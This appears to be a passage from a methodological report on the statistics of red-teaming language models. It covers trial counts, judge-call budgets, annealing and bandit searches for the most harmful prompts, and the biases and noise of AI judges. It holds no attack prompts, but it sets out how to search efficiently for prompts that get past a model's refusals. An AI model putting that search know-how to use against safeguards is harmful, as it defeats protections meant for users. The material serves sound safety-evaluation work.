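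Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove the need for repeated trials. At that temperature a model always picks its most likely next word, so its responses to the same request should be identical. But one of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B, gave five identical responses to only 17.6% of the requests, probably because of rounding differences when a graphics processor handles many requests at once. Users may also run the model at a different temperature from the one tested.

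Variation also depended heavily on the request. In one model, the most common label covered fewer than 16 of the 20 responses for 89% of copyright-related requests, but for none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

Larsen recommends only a few responses per prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 1.0, one response matched the majority label of all five 90.3% of the time, and the majority of three matched it 94.8% of the time. These figures are somewhat inflated because the sampled responses are among the five that determine the majority label. They also measure only how well a few responses identify the model's usual behaviour. A prompt with a 15% chance of compliance usually gets the majority label "refusal", but it has a 96% chance of producing at least one compliant response in 20 attempts. Three responses are too few to estimate either p(x) or the maximum.

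Freenor and colleagues estimate p(x) directly from their 50 trials per prompt and call it the attack's discoverability. They argue that if two sets of prompts have the same average success rate, the set with more prompts at the high end is more dangerous. An attacker who can pick any prompt and repeat it does benefit from a few with high success rates. But an attacker who needs at least one success on every request is better off with a small chance on each than a large chance on half of them, which is why the evenly spread set did more harm over 49 attempts in the example of the 20% average.

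Freenor and colleagues report that trials beyond 50 hardly changed their estimates. Fifty trials are easily enough to distinguish a prompt that succeeds 10% of the time from one that succeeds 60% of the time, but too few to measure rare successes well. If all 50 fail, the success rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence, and a prompt with that rate would almost certainly succeed at least once in another 100 attempts. *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) found that 100 to 200 responses per prompt was the compute-efficient range for matching a baseline level of harm.

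### New responses or more judge calls

So far, each scored trial has consisted of one new response and one judge call. If the judge is noisy and responses are expensive, it may be better to judge each response several times. Let σ_R be the standard deviation between the responses' scores when judge noise is absent, and σ_J the standard deviation of the judge noise. With m responses and k independent judge calls on each, the average score has a variance of

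σ_R²/m + σ_J²/(mk).

As before, only new responses reduce the first term. If a response costs c_R and a judge call costs c_J, the total cost is m(c_R + k·c_J). Multiplying the variance by the cost removes m and gives

σ_R²·c_R + σ_J²·c_J + k·σ_R²·c_J + σ_J²·c_R/k.

The best k minimises this product, because it gives the lowest variance for any budget and the lowest cost for any variance. Only the last two terms depend on k, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

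k = √(c_R·σ_J²/(c_J·σ_R²)).

Survey statisticians use the same kind of rule to decide how many households to visit in each village. *Optimum Sample Sizes for Two-Stage Cluster Sampling* (2025), a set of lecture notes, recommends visiting one household per village when the formula gives less than 1. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) uses a similar square-root rule to split a budget between cheap judge scores and expensive trusted labels.

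Suppose responses vary a lot and the judge's scores for the same response vary little, with σ_R = 0.4 and σ_J = 0.1, and a response costs the same as a judge call. The formula gives k = 0.25, so each response should get one judge call. Measuring the mean to within 0.1 at 95% confidence, by the bell-curve approximation, then takes 66 responses and 66 judge calls, or 132 units of cost. With two calls per response, it takes 64 responses and 128 calls, or 192 units, which is 45% more.

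Now suppose that σ_R = 0.2, σ_J = 0.3 and a response costs ten times as much as a judge call, perhaps because it requires a long conversation. The formula gives k = 4.7, which rounds to 5. The same precision then takes 23 responses and 115 judge calls, which together cost as much as 345 judge calls. With one judge call per response, it would take 50 responses and cost as much as 550 judge calls.

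Since k must be a whole number, a second judge call on each response is worthwhile only if c_R·σ_J² is more than twice c_J·σ_R². In the running example, where σ_R = 0.20 and σ_J = 0.15, a response must cost at least 3.6 times as much as a judge call. Extra judge scores can be cheap, though. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) requests eight scores for a response in a single call, so the program sends the judge its instructions and the response only once.

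Published measurements of the two variances disagree, partly because they come from different tasks. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026) collected three sets of answers from each of three AI assistants on questions about office documents, and graded each set three times. The standard deviation between sets of answers was 1.6 to 3.1 times the standard deviation between gradings, and they conclude that money is better spent on new answers than on regrading. By the formula, regrading would be worthwhile only if an answer cost at least five times as much as a grading.

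In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern on MT-Bench, a set of 80 general conversation questions. For GPT-5.2, the variance between responses to the same question was 0.076, while the leftover variance, which includes judge noise, was 0.564. If a response and a judge call cost the same, this gives k = 2.7. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, the estimated variance between responses was zero, so one response with many judge calls would be best. These values of k are too high because the leftover variance also includes lasting disagreements between judges about particular questions, which repeated calls to one judge can't remove. Zhu and colleagues recommend one judge call per response for every model. This is consistent with the formula because their budget counts only judge calls, so c_R is zero and k should be as small as possible.

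*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) attributes 44.7% of the variance in single judge scores to noise within the same question. That much noise is a reason to distrust small differences between single scores, but the figure can't determine k, which depends on how much the responses to one prompt vary.

Larsen's data are closer to red-teaming. When Qwen 2.5 gave identical responses to the same request, the judge labelled them differently in 3.6% of pairs. With only two labels, harmful and harmless, the judge noise variance is at most half that, so σ_J is at most 0.13. One request in the study got full compliance in 8 of 20 responses, which makes σ_R about 0.47. At these values, a second judge call would be worthwhile only if a response cost about 25 times as much as a call. Many of the identical responses may have been short refusals, which are easy to judge, so the noise on borderline responses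 could be higher. Still, one call per response is a sensible default for prompts that the target model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers.

### Giving more judge calls to noisier responses

The formula uses the same k for every response, but judge noise can differ greatly from one response to another. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) measured this noise on AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The variance between repeated scores was 0.001 for responses about specialised advice and 0.033 for responses about sex crimes.

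Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, use such differences to decide which responses to judge again. They start with K responses and a budget of B judge calls, and want the largest error in any of the K average scores to be as small as possible. Their method works as follows:

1. Judge every response the same number of times and estimate the variance of its scores.
2. Replace each estimate with an upper confidence limit, so that a response whose first scores happen to agree still gets more calls.
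3. Give the next call to the response with the largest limit divided by its number of calls so far.
4. Update the estimates and repeat step 3 until the budget runs out.

If the variances σᵢ² are known, steps 1 and 2 are unnecessary, and response i ends up with a share of the calls equal to σᵢ²/Σσⱼ². All the averages then have the same variance, Σσⱼ²/B. For noise that follows a bell curve, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every error is at most

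√(2 × Σσⱼ² × ln(2K/δ)/B).

The paper's theorem omits the factor of 2, but its proof includes it. When the variances are unknown, the factor in the proof is 6 instead of 2, and the logarithm is slightly larger.

Suppose the judge noise is 0.3 for 100 of 1,000 responses and 0.05 for the other 900. Getting every average within 0.1 of its true value at 95% confidence takes about 24,000 calls, with 191 for each noisy response and five or six for each of the others. If every response got the same number of calls, each would need 191, for a total of 191,000.

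The measured saving is much smaller. Saha and colleagues collected 30 ratings for each of 1,000 responses, on four qualities and from two judge models, and simulated judge calls by drawing from these ratings. They report that their method needs about half as many calls as equal allocation. In four of the eight combinations of judge and quality, the largest error with 50,000 calls using their method was no higher than with 100,000 calls spread equally. In the other four, it was 6% to 22% higher, so the saving was less than half.

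The method also depends on how many calls go into step 1. Saha and colleagues tuned this number to about 20 per response, which used 40% of the smaller budget. With about 11 per response, the advantage over equal allocation had practically disappeared by 50,000 calls. Their theorem requires more than 350 calls per response in step 1, far more than the whole budget, so it doesn't cover the experiment. A red-teamer who can make only a few calls per response can't estimate the variances well enough to benefit.

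Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, extend the approach to several judges with different prices. The best judge for a response is the one whose price times variance is lowest, so a judge at a third of the price is better unless its variance is more than three times as large. They prove that for large budgets no method can beat theirs by more than logarithmic factors. Their guarantee doesn't require scores to follow a bell curve, but it does assume that scores stay within fixed limits and that the judges' errors are independent and average to zero.

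Both papers aim to measure every response accurately rather than find the most harmful one. Suppose one of the noisy responses has an average score of about 0.4 and the leader has 0.9. Errors below 0.25 are enough to rule out the noisy response, which takes about 31 calls instead of 191. The bandit methods for random draws would stop there and spend the remaining calls on the leaders.

The mismatch is greater when the items are prompts and every trial draws a new response. If the judge answers yes or no, the variance is p(1 − p), which is highest for prompts that succeed half the time. A prompt that succeeds 50% of the time would get about five times as many trials as one that succeeds 95% of the time. The 95% prompt would get the same number as one that succeeds 5% of the time. This allocation is useful for comparing all the prompts in a test set, but a search for the worst prompt should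 also use the average scores.

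## Whether prompt scores form a smooth and fixed landscape

The budgets so far treat f(x), a prompt's average score, as fixed. Most of them depend on how f changes from one prompt to the next. Optimisation researchers call this pattern a landscape, with prompts as places, scores as heights and edits as steps. The next table lists what four guarantees assume about the landscape. All four also assume that f stays the same throughout the search.

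| Guarantee | What the scores must be like | How the search must pick prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Annealing converges | Within fixed limits | Reversible edits that connect a finite set |
| Annealing has a polynomial budget | Also no barriers | As above |
| Lipschitz bandits | No abrupt drop next to the best prompt | From any region of the set, as the method directs |
| Random draws | Within fixed limits | Independently, from one distribution |

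### What annealing needs

Bouttier and Gavra's conditions for annealing do not require smoothness, so a one-token edit may change the score from 0 to 1. They do require a finite barrier height, which is always the case for scores between 0 and 1.

The polynomial bound, about 215,000 trials in the running example, requires a barrier height of zero, so no local optimum may trap the search. Flat stretches are still allowed and can make the bound useless. Suppose that 999 prompts score 0, one scores 0.9, and the search can propose any prompt at any step. There is no barrier, but each step has only about a 1 in 999 chance of proposing the harmful prompt. If the inverse temperature grows in proportion to time, its slope must then stay below about 0.001. With the minimum running time included, the bound rises to about 3.5 × 10¹⁵ trials, whereas scoring all 1,000 prompts equally often takes 2.12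 million.

### What smoothness can buy

If similar prompts have similar scores, a few trials on one prompt also carry information about the prompts around it. Lipschitz bandit methods use this. Bubeck, Munos and colleagues (2010), in *X-Armed Bandits*, introduced one called HOO (hierarchical optimistic optimisation), which works as follows:

1. Split the set of prompts into two regions, split each of those into two, and so on, to form a tree.
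2. Give each region an optimistic estimate of the best score inside it. This is the average of the region's scores so far, plus a margin for noise and a margin for how much scores can vary within a region of that size. If the estimates for its two halves are both lower, use the higher of those instead.
3. Start with the whole set and keep moving to the half with the higher estimate, until reaching a region that has not been tried.
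4. Score one prompt from that region, update the estimates and return to step 3.

The searcher has to choose a measure of distance between prompts under which scores don't drop suddenly near the highest-scoring prompts. If the best prompt scores 0.9, any prompt 0.2 away from it must score at least 0.7. The condition is looser around lower-scoring prompts. Around a prompt that scores 0.6, 0.3 below the best, scores may drop by up to 0.3 or the distance, whichever is larger.

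The cost depends on an effective dimension d, which is unrelated to the slope d in annealing. It describes how quickly the number of separate regions of size ε that fit among the near-best prompts grows as ε shrinks. If that number grows like ε^(−d), HOO's total shortfall over n trials is of the order of n^((d+1)/(d+2)), leaving out logarithms. A prompt picked at random from those it tried then has an expected shortfall of about n^(−1/(d+2)). Setting this equal to ε gives

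n = ε^(−(d+2)).

For ε = 0.1, this is 10⁴ trials at d = 2 and 10¹² at d = 10. Bubeck and colleagues prove that no method can beat this rate by more than logarithmic factors on every landscape of a given dimension, and *Optimal Regret for Single Index Bandits* (2026) still describes the limit as tight.

These figures apply only to the expected shortfall. As with annealing, five separate runs that each succeed at least half the time can provide 95% confidence. A run of HOO has at least a 50% chance of coming within 0.05 of the best if it is long enough to reduce the expected shortfall to 0.025. Picking the best of the five results takes only about 25,000 more trials. Ignoring constant factors, the total is about 12.8 million trials at d = 2, compared with 9.3 million for scoring random draws equally.

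The two methods often need about the same number of trials. If scores fall in proportion to distance in a space of D dimensions, the share η of prompts within ε of the best is about ε^D. Random draws need on the order of 1/(ηε²) trials, or ε^(−(D+2)). The running example's η of 1 in 1,000 corresponds to three dimensions. HOO does better only when d is smaller than D, as on a landscape with a single smooth peak. If the searcher knows how quickly scores fall away from that peak, d is zero for any D, and the formula gives 100 trials.

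In practice the constants outweigh that advantage. Bubeck and colleagues derive an explicit bound for a peak where the loss grows with the square of the distance. For an expected shortfall of 0.1, the bound is about 10¹¹ trials in two dimensions and 6 × 10¹⁹ in ten. They say that the number of trials really does grow exponentially with dimension, because the search must first explore the whole space. Someone who underestimates the smoothness near this peak, by assuming that scores fall in proportion to distance, raises d from 0 to D/2. In ten dimensions that turns 100 trials into 10⁷, ignoring constants. If they overestimate the smoothness, HOO has no guarantee and may stay at a local optimum indefinitely.

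StoSOO, a related method, doesn't need to know the measure of distance. It scores a representative point of each region several times before splitting it, and considers regions of different sizes in each pass. According to *Bandits on graphs and structures* (2026), it matches the rate HOO achieves with the best possible measure, up to a logarithmic factor. *Stochastic simultaneous optimistic optimization* (2026) still assumes that the scores are locally smooth under some measure and that the noise in each trial is independent of earlier trials. Bouttier and Gavra say both methods were inefficient in practice in spaces of several dimensions, because they begin by exploring uniformly.

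A search can also represent prompts as numerical vectors, as Zhang and colleagues do before fitting a model of the scores. They limit their main search to a finite list, but annealing could search the continuous space of vectors. Rubenthaler, Rydén and Wiktorsson (2006), in *Fast simulated annealing in R^d and an application to maximum likelihood estimation*, show that classical annealing converges only logarithmically there. For a given ε, the failure probability falls like n^(−Cε) for some constant C, so halving ε squares the number of steps. Their own version cools faster and accepts large losses more readily. Its failure probability falls roughly like n^(−1/3) × (1 + ln n), which reaches 5% after about 53 million steps if the unknown constant is 1 and scores are exact. But their proof requires that proposals can reach any point from any other, with probabilities close to those of a single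 fixed distribution, which already makes the search close to drawing at random.

### Flat refusals and sharp edges

A well-trained target model refuses most harmful requests, so large parts of the landscape are probably flat at a score of 0. The evidence is indirect. Jao and Lampinen report that well-aligned models yield few positive judge scores, which makes it hard to train a forecaster of harm.

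These regions need not be perfectly flat. Angell and colleagues found that many requests which a model almost always refuses still succeed once in thousands of attempts. But a search with a normal number of trials can't detect such differences. If one prompt succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and its neighbour once in 10,000, ten scores for each are all zero about 99% of the time. Annealing then treats the two as tied and accepts the move, so it moves through the region at random.

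When the scores don't vary, a search can measure something else that does. Jao and Lampinen's forecaster, called a value probe, uses the target model's internal activations as input. They trained probes on audits of a model with 4 billion parameters, which misbehaves more readily, and used them to guide audits of a newer model with 31 billion. The average peak score was 0.11 higher than when the search chose branches at random.

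HOO's smoothness condition allows flat regions, because it hardly restricts scores far below the best, but sharp drops in score around the best prompt violate it. Suppose the best prompt scores 0.9, and changing one word makes the target refuse, which scores zero. To satisfy the condition, the distance between the two prompts must be at least 0.9. If the tree instead groups prompts by wording, the best prompt shares a region with many prompts that the target refuses, and the search may abandon that region after a few scores of zero.

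How common such edges are probably depends on what counts as a small edit. In *SAGE*, a study of automated prompt improvement for ordinary tasks, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which formatting changes alone caused large swings in accuracy. They also argue that instructions with similar meanings tend to perform similarly. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewordings changed the probability of a harmful response by orders of magnitude, so similarity of meaning may be a weaker guide to harm than to performance on ordinary tasks.

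Annealing tolerates sharp edges, but sharp edges combined with refusals raise the barrier. If refusals surround a cluster of prompts whose best member scores 0.6, a search that starts at that member has to drop to 0 to leave, so the barrier height is at least 0.6. With the same convenient constants as before, Bouttier and Gavra's bound then rises to about 4 × 10³³ trials. *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a different kind of search, where language models write algorithms. Those landscapes had many local optima and conspicuously few algorithms with scores in the middle of the range. If prompts had the same gap, a search would find few intermediate prompts to move through between refusal and serious harm.

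### Proposals that depend on the search so far

A rewriting model that favours one direction changes where annealing spends its time, even if its proposals are reversible. Suppose the model turns prompt A into B in 20% of its rewrites but B into A in only 1%. If the two prompts are equally harmful and the search moves only between them, it spends 20 times as long at B. The imbalance has the same effect as adding T × ln 20 to B's score, which is 0.30 at T = 0.1 and 0.06 at T = 0.02. A searcher can correct for this by multiplying the odds of accepting each move by the probability of the reverse proposal divided by that of the forward one. This requires access to the rewriting model's probabilities.

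When a search builds a conversation, a move may have no reverse. Each step of Jao and Lampinen's beam search adds a turn and never removes one, so its proposals are not reversible.

Many systems also show the rewriting model the search's history. In *SAGE*, software agents study the errors of the two best prompts and write new prompts to fix them. This violates the annealing theorems' assumption that each proposal depends only on the current prompt. Counting the whole history as the current state would restore that assumption, but the search could then never return to an earlier state, because a history only grows. Edits would therefore no longer lead from every state to every other, as the theorems also require.

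Such proposals may well find harmful prompts sooner, but the annealing bounds can't be used to work out how soon. The guarantee for random draws also no longer holds if the generator's context includes its earlier attempts, so each draw needs a fresh context.

### When the target or the judge changes

During a long search, the developer may update the target model or the judge, or the red team may revise the rubric that tells the judge what counts as harmful. But Zhang and colleagues explicitly hold the language model fixed, and the bandit guarantees apply only if each prompt keeps the same distribution of scores.

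If every trial came before the change, the result remains valid for the old version. Its guaranteed accuracy for the new version depends on Δ, the largest change in any prompt's average score. A prompt within ε of the old best is within ε + 2Δ of the new best, because its own score may have fallen by Δ while another prompt's rose by Δ. With ε = 0.1 and Δ = 0.05, the guarantee weakens from within 0.1 of the best to within 0.2. But Δ covers all prompts, including untested ones, and a patch aimed at one kind of attack can bring it close to 1.

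A change in the middle of a search affects methods that reuse scores the most. Suppose a revised rubric lowers every score by 0.1. The ranking of the prompts stays the same, but a candidate scored under the new rubric looks 0.1 worse than it should when compared with a current prompt scored under the old one. Methods that collect fresh scores for both prompts at each comparison avoid this error. Zhu and colleagues used the same principle when they tested *SAGE* on a mental-health chatbot. In each cycle they ran the new prompts alongside the current one and relied only on differences within the cycle, because the app and its users kept changing.

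If the change comes late, annealing will stay near the old best prompt even if the new one is elsewhere, because at T = 0.02 it accepts a 0.3 drop in score only about once in 3 million attempts. To find the new best prompt, it needs a higher temperature and most of its budget again. A search by random draws can keep its prompts but must collect new scores. If only the judge or the rubric has changed, saved responses need only new judge calls.

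Rescoring a fixed set of reference prompts can detect many of these changes. In the running example, 650 trials before and 650 after give a 95% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.05, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Each set of 650 could be ten trials on each of 65 prompts. Judging saved responses again can show whether the judge or the target caused the shift. Only judge noise remains because the responses are the same, so judging 234 of them once before and once after is enough for the same test. If scores shift on the fresh trials but not on the saved responses, the target has probably changed.

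An average over reference prompts can miss a narrow change. If a patch lowers the scores of 2 of the 65 prompts from 0.9 to 0, the average falls by only 0.03. The set should include the current leading prompts, and the evaluator should check them separately. Prompts that the target always refuses can reveal that it has become looser, but not that it has become stricter. Frequent checks need a stricter threshold, since 20 checks with a 5% false-alarm rate have a 64% chance of raising at least one false alarm.

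### Whether guided search beats independent draws

Structure is useful to the extent that it raises the hit rate. If guidance makes 1 proposal in 50 near-worst instead of 1 in 1,000, and that rate holds throughout the search, a searcher with exact scores needs 149 proposals instead of 2,995. If the guidance is misleading, the search may need far more, unless a fixed share of its proposals stays random.

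Jao and Lampinen ran the most relevant comparison, testing 18 behaviours on models of three sizes. With equal numbers of auditor and target tokens, beam search that kept branches at random beat the standard Petri audit by 0.24 in peak judge score on the smallest model and by 0.15 on the other two. Choosing branches with a value probe added another 0.06 to 0.10. A language-model judge chose branches about as well as the probe on the two smaller models, but on the largest its gain over random choice was 0.04, with a margin of error of 0.07.

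Part of the judge's gain also came from a bigger budget. Choosing branches took 288 judge calls per audit, in addition to the 96 replies from the target. If a judge call cost as much as a reply, the same money would pay for four audits with random selection, and the highest score from those four could exceed that of one guided audit. The study didn't test this comparison. A probe adds almost no cost per reply, but it requires access to the target's activations.

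Even in the random version, the auditor wrote each turn in response to the conversation so far, so the draws were not independent. Only the choice of which branches to keep was random. The results therefore show that exploring several branches and ranking them both help, but not how much the auditor's adaptive proposals contribute. Peak scores also depend on how many points in a conversation the judge scores, which can differ even when token counts are equal, and a peak can rise without any rise in actual harm.

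*SAGE* compared three strategies on ordinary tasks, running each strategy for ten rounds of three candidate prompts. In the simplest, a language model wrote varied versions of the best prompt, given a summary of that prompt's errors. The second combined and mutated good prompts, and the third used agents that ran code to diagnose errors. All three improved accuracy by at least 5 percentage points on every task. They finished within 2 points of each other, and each came first on one of the three tasks. One task had only 168 test cases, so a single accuracy figure has a standard error of about 3 points. The more elaborate strategies therefore had no clear advantage over the simplest, and none of the three drew prompts independently.

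A direct test would give guided search and independent draws the same number of scored trials, repeat both many times, and compare the final prompts on fresh scores. Neither study did this. The evidence supports guided search as a way to find harmful prompts, but it doesn't justify using fewer scored trials when the aim is a stated level of confidence.

### How to measure local structure

An evaluator can test for smoothness before running a search that relies on it. *Measuring the Evolvability Landscape to study Neutrality* (2007) describes a standard method, which is to take a random walk through the landscape and calculate the correlation between the scores of successive points. If the correlation after one step is ρ, the correlation length is −1/ln ρ steps. A longer correlation length means a smoother landscape.

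Noise makes a landscape look rougher than it is. Suppose true scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 across prompts and a correlation of 0.8 between neighbours. With the running example's noise of 0.25 and one score per prompt, only 26% of the variance in the scores reflects real differences between prompts. The observed correlation between neighbours is therefore about 0.21, and the apparent correlation length is 0.6 edits instead of 4.5.

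To remove this effect, the evaluator can score each prompt twice. The correlation between a prompt's two scores shows how much of the variance is real, which is 0.26 here. Dividing the correlation between neighbours by this number recovers the true value of 0.8. With more scores per prompt, the correction is smaller and the estimate is more precise. With about 200 pairs of neighbours and ten scores per prompt, or 4,000 trials in all, the evaluator could estimate the correlation to within roughly 0.11 at 95% confidence.

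Correlation between neighbouring prompts' true scores saves trials. If the correlation is 0.8, a well-measured neighbour predicts a prompt's true score with a standard deviation of 0.09, which is about as informative as eight scores of the prompt itself. Knowing only the average of all prompts is about as informative as three.

Zhu and colleagues used a related tool from geology, the semivariogram, which plots half the average squared difference between two prompts' scores against the distance between the prompts. They measured distance using a language model's numerical representation of each text. On two of their tasks, the correlation between scores was about 0.57 at a distance of 0.1 and below 0.2 at 0.3. On the third, it was 0.86 at 0.1 and 0.64 at 0.3, so even ordinary tasks differ widely in smoothness. Their scores were averages over dozens to hundreds of test cases, and their prompts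 were drawn from the best that the searches had found, so scores may change more abruptly around a single attack prompt.

The fitted curve is above zero at a distance of zero, and Zhu and colleagues attribute this value to noise. It could also include real jumps in score between nearly identical prompts. Scoring the same prompt repeatedly measures the noise alone, and whatever remains after subtracting it comes from those jumps.

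Refusals can distort both methods. If most sampled prompts score 0, most pairs have identical scores, and the average difference makes the landscape look smooth when it is only flat. *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (2025) makes the same point about software testing, where measures of ruggedness may not adequately describe a landscape of plateaus. The evaluator should also report how many pairs consist of two refusals.

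An average over the whole landscape is also weak evidence about the area around the worst prompts, where HOO needs smoothness. A practical test of that area is to make 50 small edits to each of five of the most harmful prompts found so far and score every edited prompt 25 times. This takes 6,250 trials and measures each edited prompt's score to within about 0.1. If nearly all the edits bring the score down to 0, the searcher should plan for as many trials as random draws would need.

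## Whether repeated judge calls average out the error

The budgets so far assume that the score errors are bounded, independent and zero on average. A scale from 0 to 1 bounds the errors, but the bell-curve shortcuts also need the right standard deviation, which depends on the judge's settings. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 responses, at levels from −3 to +3, five times at each of three sampling temperatures. Its scores for the same response had a standard deviation of 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.

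Independence and a zero average are less certain, because a judge can repeat its mistakes. Its error on one call has three parts:

- judge noise, which changes on every call
- response-level bias, which stays the same when the judge rescores a response but varies among responses to the same prompt
- prompt-level bias, which is the average error over all responses to the prompt

Sampling a new response for each trial averages out response-level bias along with judge noise, but prompt-level bias remains. For example, if a judge overrates long responses and a prompt always leads to long ones, more trials on that prompt won't remove that bias.

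### What correlated calls are worth

Suppose that the errors of k calls all have variance σ² and that any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is then kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of their average:

σ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k.

Independent calls would give σ²/k, so k correlated calls are worth only

k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, takes this formula from Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook on survey sampling. As k grows, the result approaches 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.5, even a million calls are worth less than two independent ones.

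| Correlation ρ | Worth of 3 calls | Worth of 10 calls | Worth of 100 calls | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

When one judge scores the same response repeatedly, ρ is the share of the error variance that comes from bias. If judge noise and response-level bias each have a standard deviation of 0.15, ρ is 0.5. The error of a single call then has a standard deviation of 0.21, and averaging more calls on that response cannot reduce it below 0.15.

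Treating correlated calls as independent makes a result look too certain. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested ten judges, using five open-weight models with two prompt styles each. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so ten votes carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. With that correlation, a 95% confidence interval that assumes ten independent scores covers the true value only about 75% of the time. In one comparison, they found a significant difference in 79% of samples of 100 examples when they counted every vote separately, but in 52% when they counted each example once.

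Using one judge call per scored trial avoids this problem. The response-level biases are then as independent as the responses, so Hoeffding's inequality holds and the average converges to f(x).

### How bias limits accuracy

Let h(x) be a prompt's true score and B(x) its prompt-level bias, so that

f(x) = h(x) + B(x).

If all the tester knows is that the bias is at most β in either direction, the random error must fit into what is left of ε. Hoeffding's formula then becomes

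n = ln(2/δ)/(2(ε − β)²).

Achieving ε = 0.1 at 95% confidence requires 185 trials with no bias, 738 with β = 0.05 and 4,612 with β = 0.08. At β = 0.1, no number of trials is enough.

A search is less sensitive to bias than a measurement is, because a bias that is the same for every prompt doesn't change the ranking. If the biases of two prompts can differ by up to w, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + w, much as it does when scores change after a search.

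More trials can make the wrong choice more likely. Suppose two prompts have true scores of 0.80 and 0.70, and the judge's biases are −0.05 and +0.08. With more trials, their average scores approach 0.75 and 0.78. Given the running example's standard deviation of 0.25, the less harmful prompt has the higher average 53% of the time after one trial each, 80% after 100 and 99.6% after 1,000.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges' accuracy against human labels varies with the attack and the target model, so there is little reason to expect the same bias everywhere. Correcting for bias requires trusted labels, usually from people. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half.

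### What a sampling temperature of zero does

Testers often set the judge's sampling temperature to 0 so that it always picks the most likely next word. Suppose a judge gives the verdict "harmful" a probability of 55% for one response and 45% for another. At a temperature of 1, repeated calls average 0.55 and 0.45, which reflects the judge's probabilities. At a temperature of 0, the first response always scores 1 and the second always scores 0. If the first response is harmless, every call repeats the same error, so ρ is 1 and a hundred calls give no more information than one.

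Lower temperatures seem to make judges steadier without making them more accurate. In the test with 30 responses, the average of five scores correlated at about 0.88 with the true level at all three temperatures. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how unstable two Qwen3 models were when choosing between two answers. On its harder questions, the larger model's instability stayed between 0.405 and 0.415 at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9, and the smaller model's stayed close to 0.38.

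A temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee repeatable verdicts. In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) examined an open-source safety evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool called its judge without setting a temperature, so the judge ran at the provider's default of 1. Over 20 identical runs, the verdicts on some borderline items disagreed up to about half the time. Tamba then made 690 calls under seven conditions, using two providers and three tiers of model. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the flips, but the verdict still changed on one or two of the seven borderline items, even when a further setting forced the judge to take the single most likely token. The test provides little evidence about clear-cut items, whose verdicts are much less likely to flip. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer accept a temperature setting, so testers who use them as judges can't set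 it to 0.

*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) also found safety judges that changed their votes at temperature 0, and traced this partly to randomness in the software that runs the model. Such small disturbances can change a vote only if the judge rates the two options almost equally. The paper recommends running these judges several times and averaging the results.

Repeated judge calls can also agree perfectly because the answers were stored and reused. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that 99.8% of the sets of repeated judgments initially contained identical copies, because the service relaying the calls had stored the first answer and resent it. The measured judge noise was therefore zero. Anand discovered this from the response identifiers, which testers can check before they trust an estimate of judge noise.

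### What happens when only the judge changes

If a tester keeps the responses fixed and changes the judge, any change in the scores comes from the judging. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) did this with Garak, a widely used tool that tests language models for vulnerabilities. They collected about 23,000 responses from three target models in 25 attack categories and labelled them with both Garak's default evaluators and a Grok 4.1 judge. The two sets of labels differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 categories and on more than half in six. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% to 97% across categories. Reported success rates varied by up to 33% in either direction depending on the evaluator.

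Most of Garak's default evaluators look for fixed words or patterns, so swapping one language-model judge for another might matter less. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* tested that case on 141 responses from the AILuminate safety benchmark. Three judge models scored the responses repeatedly, under five wordings of the judge's instructions. Three sources accounted for most of the variance in the benchmark's average score:

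- 43.8% came from the choice of judge
- 16.7% came from judges disagreeing about particular responses
- 12.4% came from judges reacting differently to the same wording

The general effect of wording and the noise between repeated calls each contributed less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49% compared with one of each, at nine times the cost. Running every combination with eight repeats would cost 120 times as much and cut it by only another 5%. These shares are a rough guide for a search, because the noise between calls had largely averaged out over 141 responses. That noise matters much more for a prompt with only a few scores.

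A response's layout can also change its score. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) rewrote responses in ways that should leave the score unchanged, such as adding blank lines, indenting or paraphrasing. They tested four judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none was reliable on every benchmark. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and on student essays, layout changes made the judges less reliable than paraphrasing did. The judges were more consistent when giving yes-or-no verdicts on harm than when grading essays from 1 to 6, where one judge kept its grade for only 40% of paraphrased essays. Each of these tests used ten samples, so a single changed score moved the result by 10 percentage points. In a separate test, the researchers edited 16 records of AI agents at work so that the agents broke the rules. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 11 of the violations,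 and the other three judges recognised 14 each.

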